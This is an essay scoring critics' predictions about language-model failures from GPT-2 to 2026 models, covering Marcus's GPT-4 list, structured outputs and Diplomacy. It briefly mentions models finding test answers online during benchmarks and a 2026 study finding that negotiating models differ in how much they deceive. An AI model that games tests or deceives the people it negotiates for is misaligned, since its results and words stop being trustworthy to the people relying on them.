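# How critics' predictions of language-model failures turned out, 2020–2025

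## The models, the critics and what they predicted

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, and writes by picking likely pieces one after another. Between 2019 and 2026, such programs went from producing a coherent page of prose after a few tries to doing long stretches of professional work. Throughout those years, a number of researchers and writers, referred to here as the critics, argued publicly that language models, or deep learning in general (the training of large artificial neural networks on data), lacked something that more data and computing power would not supply. Several of them build AI systems for a living, and one, Yann LeCun, helped found deep learning. Some also went on record predicting that the next generation of models, not yet released, would still fail at particular things.

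### How the models work

Training starts with a very large amount of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the token that actually came next probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p approaches 0. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process billions of times.

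Training a model to predict the next token doesn't involve marking sentences as true or false, and nobody teaches the model to add. It learns about sums or capital cities only when that helps it predict the next token. Most of the critics start from this fact.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 had begun to answer questions, summarize and translate without being trained for those tasks, though far less well than specialized systems. It also wrote about fires burning under water, which OpenAI listed as a failure of "world modeling".

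GPT-3 was built and trained in largely the same way as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could pick up a task from the prompt, the text that a user supplies. They typically put 10 to 100 worked examples before a new question and did not change the model's parameters. Larger models made better use of the examples. GPT-3 still struggled with some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because it was trained to continue text, it did not always answer a question entered on its own.

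Instruction training closed much of that gap. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from helpfully following a user's instructions. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses that contractors had written to prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own responses to the same prompt, and a second network was trained to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, using the second network's predictions as the reward. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The smaller model still made things up and accepted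 false premises in questions. After this, a new model could differ from the last one as much in its training as in its size.

In 2022 users found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's results on some problems, because the model wrote out intermediate steps before it answered. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes reasoning models as a specialized extension of that trick. Reinforcement learning on their written steps trains these models to work through problems without a special prompt. The first widely used reasoning model was o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it learned to catch its own mistakes and drop approaches that weren't working, and it did better the longer it worked on a problem. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of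 the problems on average. The o1 model solved 74% with one try at each, 83% using its most common answer from 64 tries, and 93% using answers that a scoring program chose from 1,000 tries. Anyone checking a forecast against o1 has to choose which of these scores to use.

Tool use raises a similar problem. A model uses a tool when it calls an outside program, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a web search, and uses the result. OpenAI (2025) trained its o3 model by reinforcement learning to decide when to use tools. With access to the programming language Python, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, and the company warned readers not to compare its scores with tools to those of models without them. A model with web search can also find the answers to the test online, so OpenAI blocked some websites and marked suspicious attempts as wrong.

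By 2025, a model's name no longer identified exactly what a person was testing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a combination of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. A report that GPT-5 got a question wrong might describe an answer from the fast model when the reasoning model would have answered correctly.

The latest models are designed more for doing work on a computer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and designed it to operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person would, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates its successor to November 17, and OpenAI recommends Astra for users' hardest projects in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic had announced its competing release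 eight days earlier in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion parameters; next-word prediction only |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters; picks up tasks from examples in the prompt |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | GPT-3 with instruction training |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Takes images as well as text; size never published |
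| September 2024 | o1 | Reinforcement learning on written reasoning |
| April 2025 | o3 | Decides for itself when to search the web or run code |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fast model and reasoning model behind one router |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Operates ordinary software through the screen |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Long technical projects; in testing, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours |
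| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Better professional work than GPT-6 Astra, at lower cost |

### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who works on commonsense reasoning, wrote many of their critiques together. Marcus speaks for both in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a 2022 reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. They argued that language models lacked a world model, an internal picture of things, people and causes from which a system can work out what would happen next. In their view, longer word sequences make a system better at matching patterns but never give it a world model. They proposed joining neural networks to symbolic systems, which store facts and rules explicitly and apply them the way a program does.

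The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model cannot, even in principle, learn meaning from its training data. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data consist of form, which is the marks or bytes themselves. The paper defines meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can intend to convey by it. Understanding is getting from e to i. Because the training data contain expressions but no intents, Bender and Koller argued, a model has nothing from which to learn how the two are paired.

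Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the line and answers in that speaker's place. It can keep up small talk. But when the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it never learned which things in the world the words stand for. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text the octopus sees makes no difference to the argument.

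LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on deep learning, and was for years the chief AI scientist of Meta's research lab. He now chairs the company AMI Labs. His criticism of language models concerns the physical world. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as something that takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and predicts the state at t + 1. A machine with a world model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a desired state. LeCun thinks predicting words works as well as it does because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give each word a probability. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. His alternative is to train systems that predict an abstract summary of what happens next and ignore unpredictable details. He has no doubt that machines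 will one day match people in every domain.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has spent a career on automated planning, argues that language models produce text that resembles plans without checking that each step is possible, and that they are best used to propose ideas to a separate program that checks them. François Chollet, who wrote the widely used deep-learning library Keras, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a skill it was not prepared for, so he thinks a model could excel at every familiar test and still show very little intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, concluded from GPT-3's confident replies to nonsensical questions that the model wrote fluently without understanding.

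### Why the forecasts matter

These positions are hard to test, as the critics' own texts show. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from text alone, without paired translations. They write that if such systems ever matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation may not require understanding. That view is coherent, but it means their thesis could still hold after a result that appeared to refute it.

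Marcus grants that the chance of a right answer to any given question had risen since GPT-2, but he still sees "zero qualitative change" because, he argues, the newer models had simply absorbed more text. Reading the results this way means treating wrong answers as evidence of a missing world model and right answers as evidence of a larger training set. Marcus says that if language models on their own ever stop being weak at understanding the world, "I can retire", but he doesn't specify what score would count against his view.

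In a letter to the blog Shtetl-Optimized, the psychologist Steven Pinker defends this way of working. He separates the question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether making such models bigger is a good way to build better AI. He argues that the tests Marcus and Davis devised probe the first question, and that scientists do not stake a hypothesis on a single benchmark fixed in advance. This is a reasonable defense for the first question, but it does little for anyone asking the second, which was the subject of most of the public argument.

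The critiques also exempt some systems. Bender and Koller exempt those that get some signal beyond raw text, such as photographs matched with sentences, or code that comes with its expected outputs. Marcus exempts hybrids with symbolic parts. LeCun limits his critique to "pure" language models, which he says exclude systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best. The table shows that developers added human rankings in 2022, images in 2023, trained reasoning in 2024 and, in 2025, a code interpreter that the model can call on its own. Defenders of the critiques can say that developers conceded the point with each addition, while opponents can say that what everyone calls a language model now does what critics said language models would not do. No experiment will settle this disagreement, since both sides can be right.

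A claim about what the next model will get wrong is much easier to check, because people can try the model once it comes out. In the same reply to Alexander, Marcus offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis, given unrestricted access, would need no more than a day to find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. At the end of 2022 he published a list of seven predictions about GPT-4. The wording of such predictions leaves plenty to argue over, but they are at least tied to a particular model and date.

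Many of the critics' best-known statements report failures of existing models and predict nothing about later ones. Davis, for example, asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it arrived at nine months. That report remains true however later models answer. It becomes a prediction only when somebody adds that the next model will fail too, and readers on both sides have tended to assume the critic meant this. Some statements combine a report with a prediction. Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", got no correct answer in five tries, and called the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". The part about GPT-2 reports a test result, but the part about "any pure LM" is a prediction, which has no end date and covers only models that count as "pure".

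Most of the predicted failures fall into four kinds. The first is errors in arithmetic and mathematics, where the right answer follows from a rule, so a model that predicts what usually comes next should make mistakes once the numbers get unusual. The second is errors in multi-step reasoning and planning, where each step must be valid in the situation the earlier steps created, so one early error ruins everything after it. The third is errors with new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a system may handle red cubes and blue balls well but still get a blue cube on top of a red ball wrong. The fourth is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. This prediction follows almost directly from the training objective, since an invented reference with a plausible author and title can be as likely a string of words as a real one.

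## How to turn a critic's sentence into a claim that can be scored

Most of the critics' predictions were only a sentence or two in an essay and left out details needed to score them. The scorer has to fill in those details, usually after the results are known, when it's easy to pick the reading that gives the verdict they hoped for. A fixed procedure makes that harder and lets other people see where they would have chosen differently.

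### The procedure

The first step is to copy the exact words, the date and the place of publication, because paraphrasing tends to make a claim stronger. Marcus predicted in December 2022 that GPT-4's reasoning would "still be unreliable". Readers easily misremember this as the much stronger prediction that GPT-4 would be unable to reason.

The next step is to decide whether the sentence is a forecast or only reports a test. A forecast is about a later model or date, or about every model of some kind. Some forecasts are conditional. In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus wrote that according to rumor GPT-4 had essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, and that "if so" it would lack a world model. OpenAI never published the architecture, so outsiders can't check whether the condition held.

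What remains is to set the resolution criteria, the rules that say what evidence makes the prediction true or false. There are five things to fix:

1. The system. A model that answers at once, the same model writing out its reasoning first, and the same model with a code interpreter can give three different results.
2. The task. Did the critic mean one exact question, or the kind of question it stood for?
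3. The success rate. Nine times in ten may be reliable enough for a brainstorming aid, but not for software that issues refunds.
4. The deadline. Without one, a prediction that something will happen can never turn out false.
5. The judge. The person who made the prediction is a poor choice, and so is that person's loudest opponent.

When the critic left out a detail, the scorer should supply what a reader at the time would have assumed, and should say so. If two readings are equally fair, the scorer should report a verdict for each. For example, "Hallucinations will still be common" might mean one answer in five or one in a hundred, and the prediction can be wrong under the first reading and right under the second. The critic shouldn't get credit or blame for any number the scorer adds.

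### Existence, reliability and impossibility claims

An existence claim is a prediction that people will still find some failures. A single failure makes it true. A thorough search that finds none is evidence against it but can't conclusively refute it, because the next try might find one.

A reliability claim predicts that a model won't succeed often enough for anyone to depend on it. To be scored, the claim must state a success rate, so that a tester can run the model on a fair sample of tasks and compare its actual rate with the stated one. If the critic gives no rate, each side can choose its own after seeing the results.

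An impossibility claim predicts that no model of a given kind will ever do a particular thing. One clear success refutes it, unless the model got lucky or copied the answer. Marcus came close to making such a claim in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, in the spring of 2023. He wrote that GPTs "on their own don't do scientific discovery" and that their forte "always will be" making things up. The words "always will be" make the second statement a forecast with no end date. When a model does succeed, people usually argue about whether it counts as the kind of model the claim described, which here means arguing about what "on their own" excludes.

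These claims differ enormously in how much risk the critic takes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a fraction e of the time, and people ask it n separate questions. The chance that every answer is right is (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e)^n

| Error rate (e) | Number of tries (n) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
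| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99.995% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 95% |

If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, it makes a hundredth as many mistakes, and its users would notice at once. But a prediction that mistakes would remain is correct for both versions. Even at 0.1%, a model makes about three mistakes in 3,000 questions, and a popular model gets far more questions than that on its first day.

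The formula assumes that each try is independent and equally likely to fail. Real critics need fewer tries because they look for weak spots instead of asking questions at random. If a model fails 0.1% of ordinary questions but 10% of some awkward kind, a critic who knows to ask that kind needs about 29 tries instead of 3,000.

By the same arithmetic, demonstrating high reliability takes many tests. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tries can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A critic can show that a failure exists with one screenshot. It's useful to know that a product still fails sometimes, but a critic earns little credit as a forecaster for a correct existence claim unless the critic limits the search in advance. Marcus did this in 2022, when he offered to find GPT-4's failures with Davis in a day.

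### Marcus's seven predictions about GPT-4

Marcus published the seven predictions on December 25, 2022, less than three months before GPT-4 came out. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and that GPT-4 would eclipse ChatGPT, but the predictions mostly concern problems he expected to remain. None of them includes a success rate, and only two include a time limit.

The table's last column applies the same words to the best models of late 2026. In 2022, Marcus made the first six predictions about GPT-4 only, so the column shows how long each one held, and a "false" there isn't a mistake on his part.

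| | Prediction | Type of claim | What would have refuted it | GPT-4 in 2023 | Best models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stupid errors that are hard to anticipate | Existence | A long public search that found almost none, or a correct list of them in advance | True | True, though errors are much rarer |
| 2 | Unreliable reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world, though GPT-4 will solve many old test items | Reliability, plus a forecast of success | A high success rate on new, long problems; for the second part, failure on most old items | True on both counts | Largely false for mathematics; elsewhere it depends on the task and the rate |
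| 3 | Hallucinations common and easy to induce | Reliability ("common") and existence ("easily induced") | A low rate in ordinary use; determined users who can't induce any | True | Still possible to induce; "common" depends on the rate chosen |
| 4 | Output that other programs can't rely on | Reliability | Developers who connect the model directly to a database and get predictable results | True | False for format; no agreed rate for meaning |
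| 5 | Not a general intelligence; unaided, can't beat Cicero at Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or run a versatile household robot | Impossibility, for one model | One clear success at Diplomacy; sustained success at the others | True | True for the car and the robot; open for Cicero |
| 6 | Alignment unsolved; people find concealed bias within days or months | Mostly existence, partly dated | Months of searching without an example | True | True |
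| 7 | Scaling is only part of the answer, and within a decade the field's focus shifts to combining techniques | Impossibility ("scaling alone"), plus a dated trend | A trustworthy general intelligence from scaling alone; no shift by the end of 2032 | Too early | Disputed |

The prediction about stupid errors was close to certain, for the reasons in the formula. The more interesting half of the prediction was that people would find it hard to anticipate which requests would go wrong. Someone could have refuted that by listing GPT-4's mistakes in advance, but nobody did. When GPT-4 was released, Marcus complained in an article republished by Communications of the ACM that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the model for anyone to predict its failures. Language models have continued to combine impressive ability with erratic behavior. *PieArena* (2026) tested language agents against business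 students at negotiation and found that several matched or beat them, but it lists robustness and trustworthiness as open problems.

Marcus used "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what people want. Refuting that prediction would have required researchers to agree that the problem was solved, which they didn't in 2023 and don't now. *PieArena* reports that models differ in how much they deceive and how well they follow instructions. The prediction that concealed bias would be found "within days or months" has a deadline, which is rare in this literature, but it was always unlikely to fail with millions of people looking. The prediction that some of GPT-4's advice would be "head-scratchingly bad" needs only one bad piece of advice to come true.

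Marcus had evidence for his hallucination prediction almost immediately. Microsoft's Bing was already using GPT-4, and in April 2023 he cited a case in which Bing had accused a lawyer of sexual harassment after misreading an article that reported the opposite. More than three years later, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) still listed "not make stuff up" as something people can usually do and machines struggle with. A later section covers measured hallucination rates. Marcus's prediction also included two further claims. The first, that safeguards would swing between too weak and too strong, is not worth scoring because only perfect safeguards could have refuted it. The second, that bad actors would eventually replicate much of GPT-4 without its safeguards, could have failed but came true, since anyone can now download a model better than GPT-4 and modify it.

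Marcus's prediction about reasoning contains the most useful sentence in the list, a concession that GPT-4 would "solve many of the individual specific items used in prior benchmarks". He was right, and he acknowledged at GPT-4's release that it did "astonishingly well" on standardized exams such as the LSAT. The concession also limits what can be used as evidence against him. If GPT-4 answers a question that Marcus and Davis published in 2020, it has done what he predicted. Only new questions of the same kind can count, preferably long ones, since he expected trouble "particularly in longer and more complex scenarios".

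The claim that language models are unreliable on long and complex problems held up for GPT-4, which Marcus pointed out played chess about as well as a computer from 1978. For mathematics, it has not held up since. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give infinite speeds. A check in the programming language Lean certified the proof. One proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds, so strictly it doesn't refute the claim, but it is very hard to reconcile with it.

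Marcus also predicted that GPT-4 would either resist medical questions or "occasionally" give dangerous nonsense. The word "occasionally" makes this an existence claim. He added that the model would not be trustworthy enough to give reliable medical advice. This is a reliability claim, and it needed a number for comparison, such as how often doctors give bad advice. Without one, the prediction doesn't help a clinic decide whether to use the model.

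### Feeding other programs

Marcus took more risk when he predicted that developers would not be able to connect GPT-4's output to other programs "with predictable results". He named two uses, databases and virtual assistants, and engineers can measure how predictable the results are in each.

Programs often exchange data in a text format called JSON, and a developer can write a schema that specifies which fields the text must contain and what type of value goes in each. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that, on a test of complicated schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. Marcus was therefore right, by a wide margin, about the model he was discussing.

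A new version of GPT-4o, released in August 2024, scored 93% without outside help. OpenAI said this wasn't reliable enough for developers. If an assistant makes ten such calls in a row and each independently has a 93% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 48% of the time.

OpenAI closed the remaining gap with ordinary software that converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar now allows and sets the probability of all the others to zero, so the model can't put a bracket in the wrong place. With this constraint, the score was 100%. The constraint also worked on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had failed the test on its own.

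A scorer therefore has to decide whether the grammar is part of the system. Marcus wrote that developers would not be able to hook the output up "simply and directly". A developer in 2024 who switched on one setting would probably have called that simple, but a critic could fairly answer that the model still wasn't doing it by itself.

The existence version of the claim was still correct despite the perfect score. OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024) records that for about two days in December 2024 some customers received output that broke their schemas. This incident is enough to score an existence claim as correct, but for a reliability claim it is only a short outage.

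Marcus predicted that developers would not be able to map what users say onto what users want "reliably enough". A grammar doesn't help with that. In OpenAI's example, a customer asks for last May's orders that arrived late. The model can return a well-formed database query for the wrong month. Scoring the prediction requires a number for "reliably enough", and nobody supplied one. By late 2026 people routinely let models operate databases, browsers and other software for hours, so the broad version of the prediction no longer holds, even though many individual requests still go wrong.

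### Beating Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who command armies and fleets in early twentieth-century Europe. They negotiate in private, then submit their orders simultaneously, and they don't have to keep their promises. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a separate planning program. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, according to *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024).

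Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would not beat Cicero at Diplomacy "without external aids". This is the easiest item on the list to test because it specifies an opponent, a game and a condition. It was also fairly likely to come true, since Cicero, unlike GPT-4, was built for the game. The evidence strongly supports him for 2023. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested several models on a minimal single-player version of Diplomacy, and only GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 could finish it. The others had not won after 20 years of game time.

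In the later paper *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model specifically for the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. Against a mixed population of programs, it won slightly more often than Cicero, 22.3% of games to 20.5%. An average player among seven equals would win about 14.3%. DipLLM also won more than that share against six copies of Cicero that used planning search, though it used no search itself.

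It is unclear whether this refutes the prediction for later models. DipLLM had no external aid during play, but Xu and colleagues trained it on an older Diplomacy program's games, with moves scored by a search program. They also had it choose orders one unit at a time, so it didn't have to consider every combination at once. Without the training and this division of the problem, the language model won none of its games against six copies of the older program. DipLLM also didn't play the version of Diplomacy that made Cicero famous, in which players talk to each other.

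In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues got ordinary models to play that full version with no special training. Their software describes the board in text, works out the nearest enemies and lists every legal move, but the game still rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid. The opponents were six copies of a small language model, not Cicero. No one seems to have tested an unmodified model of late 2026 against Cicero with negotiation, though the match would be easy to arrange. The newer model would probably have a good chance, but that is a guess, and an untested claim should be recorded as "open".

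The rest of this prediction was much safer. A general language model that drives a car reliably by itself still doesn't exist, and neither does a robot like Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. Marcus put these in the same numbered item as Cicero and "arbitrary tasks". It's better to score each part separately, because a single mark would be hard to assign if GPT-4 beat Cicero but couldn't drive.

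### Whether tools and reasoning training count for or against the critics

The seventh prediction has the longest time horizon. Marcus wrote that scaling alone, which he described as building bigger models until they absorb the whole internet, would help "only to a point". He predicted that trustworthy general intelligence would come from systems with more structure, more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning, and that within a decade the field would shift from scaling language models to combining them with other techniques.

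Since then developers have added reinforcement learning on written reasoning, code interpreters, web search and proof checkers. Marcus thinks these additions prove him right. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting Claude read, write and run software. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written in April 2026 after the program's source code leaked, he described a 3,167-line file near its center that consists of fixed rules with 486 branch points. He argued that Anthropic needed certain patterns to be right every time, so it used classical programming there instead of relying on the model. He calls the combination neurosymbolic, meaning part neural network and part explicit rules. He also counts code interpreters, because a model that calls code is handing part of the work to a symbolic system. On this reading, the best AI products became good when their makers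 adopted the approach he had been recommending for 25 years.

The history of structured output gives this some support. OpenAI trained a better model that reached 93%, but needed a grammar to reach 100%. The Navier–Stokes proof is convincing largely because Lean checked it.

On the opposite reading, language models deserve the credit because they learned to use the tools. This argument often starts from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that general methods that exploit computing power end up beating systems built on researchers' own ideas about thinking. Brooker (2025) sees no conflict between that lesson and models that write and run code, because nobody has to build ideas about human thinking into the system. The model writes the program, and a computer executes it more reliably and with less computation than a neural network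 would.

Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the big change in AI programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. He credits Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code, and quotes Simon Willison's view that the models had crossed "an invisible capability line". If the fixed rules mattered most, it's odd that the jump came with a new model.

A proper test would change one part at a time, comparing an old and a new model with the same surrounding software, then the same model with and without that software. The schema scores come close to this, and they don't clearly favor either side. Changing the model raised the score from under 40% to 93%. Adding the grammar fixed the new model's format and would have fixed the old model's too, but it did nothing for the content, which only a better model improves.

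There are two problems with scoring Marcus's prediction as fully correct. First, almost every neural network in use sits inside ordinary software with many IF statements. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, then most AI products already were when he made the prediction, and it could hardly have failed. Second, his 2022 essay ends by predicting a need for "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". The rules in Claude Code manage a program's inputs and outputs, and contain no knowledge of people, objects or causes. Marcus more or less grants this, since he describes neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point and expects the other steps to follow.

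He deserves partial credit. He defined scaling as bigger models and more text, and developers went on to add reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which is a different kind of training even if it also takes enormous computing power. It is harder to call this training symbolic, because a reasoning model working without tools still produces one token after another. So o1's results without tools count against both "scaling alone", in his narrow sense, and the idea that the missing ingredient had to be an explicit symbolic part.

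It is fairest to score the prediction as three separate claims. First, scaling in the 2022 sense turned out to be only part of what developers used. Second, the field did shift its focus toward combining techniques, well within the decade. Third, frontier systems don't yet use new architectures with world models at their core, and they have progressed much further without them than the essay would lead a reader to expect.

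Whichever reading a scorer chooses has to apply to the whole list. The prediction about Cicero excludes external aids, while the seventh prediction counts them in the critic's favor. Taken together, a model that fails alone confirms the Cicero prediction, and a model that succeeds with tools confirms the seventh. Only success without tools could count against both, so a scorer should record which aids were present in every test.

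### The same predictions for GPT-5

Marcus first assessed his predictions in April 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release. He wrote that none had proved incorrect and that every flaw he expected to persist had persisted. This is defensible for the first six, but the seventh still had more than nine years to run. Marcus was more careful in *Review of past predictions* (2025), where he judged that the predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending.

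In the summer of 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out, Marcus published the list again in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. He gave seven predictions, then revealed at the end that he had taken nearly all of the text from the 2022 essay and replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. "I was right on the money then," he added. This works very well as rhetoric, because if the same paragraph describes two models released more than two years apart, perhaps the newer one still has most of the same flaws.

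The edits removed the lines about medical advice and the forecast that bad actors would copy the model. They also broadened the prediction about feeding other programs, which now covers "virtual assistants and agents". The phrase "within a decade" stayed, so that deadline moved from 2032 to 2035, but the reference to histories written in 2043 did not change.

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, and people posted its errors within hours. Marcus, in *GPT-5*, collected them: illegal chess moves, mislabeled pictures, a botched physics demonstration. He also reported that it had answered several of his own first questions correctly and failed only on images. Some defenders replied that an older model was still producing the images, which again raised the question of which system was being judged. He told Fortune (2025) that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" but wasn't the leap people had been led to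 expect. Many others were disappointed too. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, concluded that the extra training developers now did after the main run could improve products but could not sustain large leaps.

Marcus said he would have been impressed if users had gone a week without finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors and hallucinations". This is a real criterion with a time limit, though he stated it only after the release. The result also depends heavily on how many people use the model. If a million people ask ten questions each in that week, a model that errs once in 100,000 answers will still produce about 100 errors, which users can post on social media. If only a thousand people ask ten questions each, the same model will probably make no errors that week.

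So the errors confirm the reissued list's claims that such errors exist, but a much better model's errors would have confirmed them too. The prediction about feeding a model's output to other programs fared worse. When Marcus republished it, OpenAI had been offering schema-matching output for a year. At the end of 2025, Marcus still judged that agents had not proved reliable. By April 2026, he was calling Claude Code, which uses a model's output to drive other programs, the biggest advance since the language model. He can reconcile this with his prediction by crediting the rules around the model, but then developers can no longer use the prediction to anticipate what will happen when they try to build something.

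He said he had been most deeply wrong in a different forecast, that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

### A forecaster who declined to set criteria

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to predictions like this in *gpt-4 prediction*, written in late 2022, and refused to make specific forecasts about GPT-4's abilities. Research on larger models had found few usable trends. Some abilities improved smoothly with size, while others stayed at zero and then jumped. Whether a model "had" an ability could depend on how the question was phrased. GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator. Under those conditions, nostalgebraist argued, a precise forecast is a gamble, and readers will mistake lucky forecasters for insightful ones.

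In the example, no GPT could yet read Morse code, so "GPT-4 won't read Morse code" looked like a safe prediction. But nostalgebraist expected some larger model to read it and had no reason to think GPT-4 would be too small. A correct prediction would therefore have shown nothing about GPT-4 or the forecaster. This is a good objection, because the procedure can make a claim easy to score even when the result would be uninformative.

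The post then makes a prediction anyway, that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". Businesses would use it for roughly the same things as GPT-3, such as marketing copy and some help with code, and in roughly the same amounts. The author acknowledged that there might be no unambiguous way to decide the outcome, but the post gives considerable detail for judging it. It describes one world in which businesses get fundamentally new things, such as all the work of a junior software developer, and another in which they get more of the same. The prediction covers at least one year from the commercial release, and the post accepts that it would fail in spirit if price were the only obstacle. As a tie-breaker, the post uses OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth for 2023 and 2024, saying that either the projection or the prediction would come true, "but not both".

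OpenAI's revenue grew dramatically in both years, so the forecast failed by the tie-breaker, and "roughly the same amounts" was plainly wrong. The forecast does better on the comparison of the two worlds. GPT-4 did not do a junior developer's whole job in the year after its release, and Fowler's turning point for programming came more than two and a half years after GPT-4. Much of the revenue came from people paying for ChatGPT, not from the business use the post was about.

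The reasoning behind the forecast is easier to judge than the forecast itself. The author thought language models were of limited use because nobody knew how to use them, and that a chat assistant would hide this problem without solving it. An employee at an ordinary company would try the assistant, find that it didn't work in any familiar sense, and use something else. In fact, most people took up the technology through the chat window. A reader can establish all this from the post and a few public facts because the author, despite declining to set criteria, gave a time frame, a comparison and a figure that someone else would report. Marcus's first six predictions give a scorer less to work with.

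## How to rerun a critic's test questions on later models

To rerun an old test question, someone types it into a new model and reads the answer. People did this repeatedly between 2020 and 2025 with questions from Marcus and Davis. Two reruns in June 2022, days apart, gave opposite results. Neither side cheated, but they chose different questions and graded the answers differently.

### Five years of reruns

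In January 2020, Marcus published a set of sentences that GPT-2 had finished badly. Scott Alexander quotes nine of them in *My Bet*. When told that two trophies were on a table and one more was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". This was a judgment on GPT-2 and advice to funders, and didn't mention later models.

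GPT-3 came out a few months later. OpenAI didn't give Marcus and Davis access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, an acquaintance who had it, ran their questions in August. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs, which cover about 80 prompts. Most prompts are little stories that break off in the middle. In one, you have a bad cold, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, and you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, meaning nearly right or barely possible. They used some of the failures in an article for MIT Technology Review.

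In June 2022 Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six of the failed prompts from that article. It got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the scoring is, and he scored it 4.5 out of six on the others. He wrote that each deficiency Marcus found "gets corrected within a year or two".

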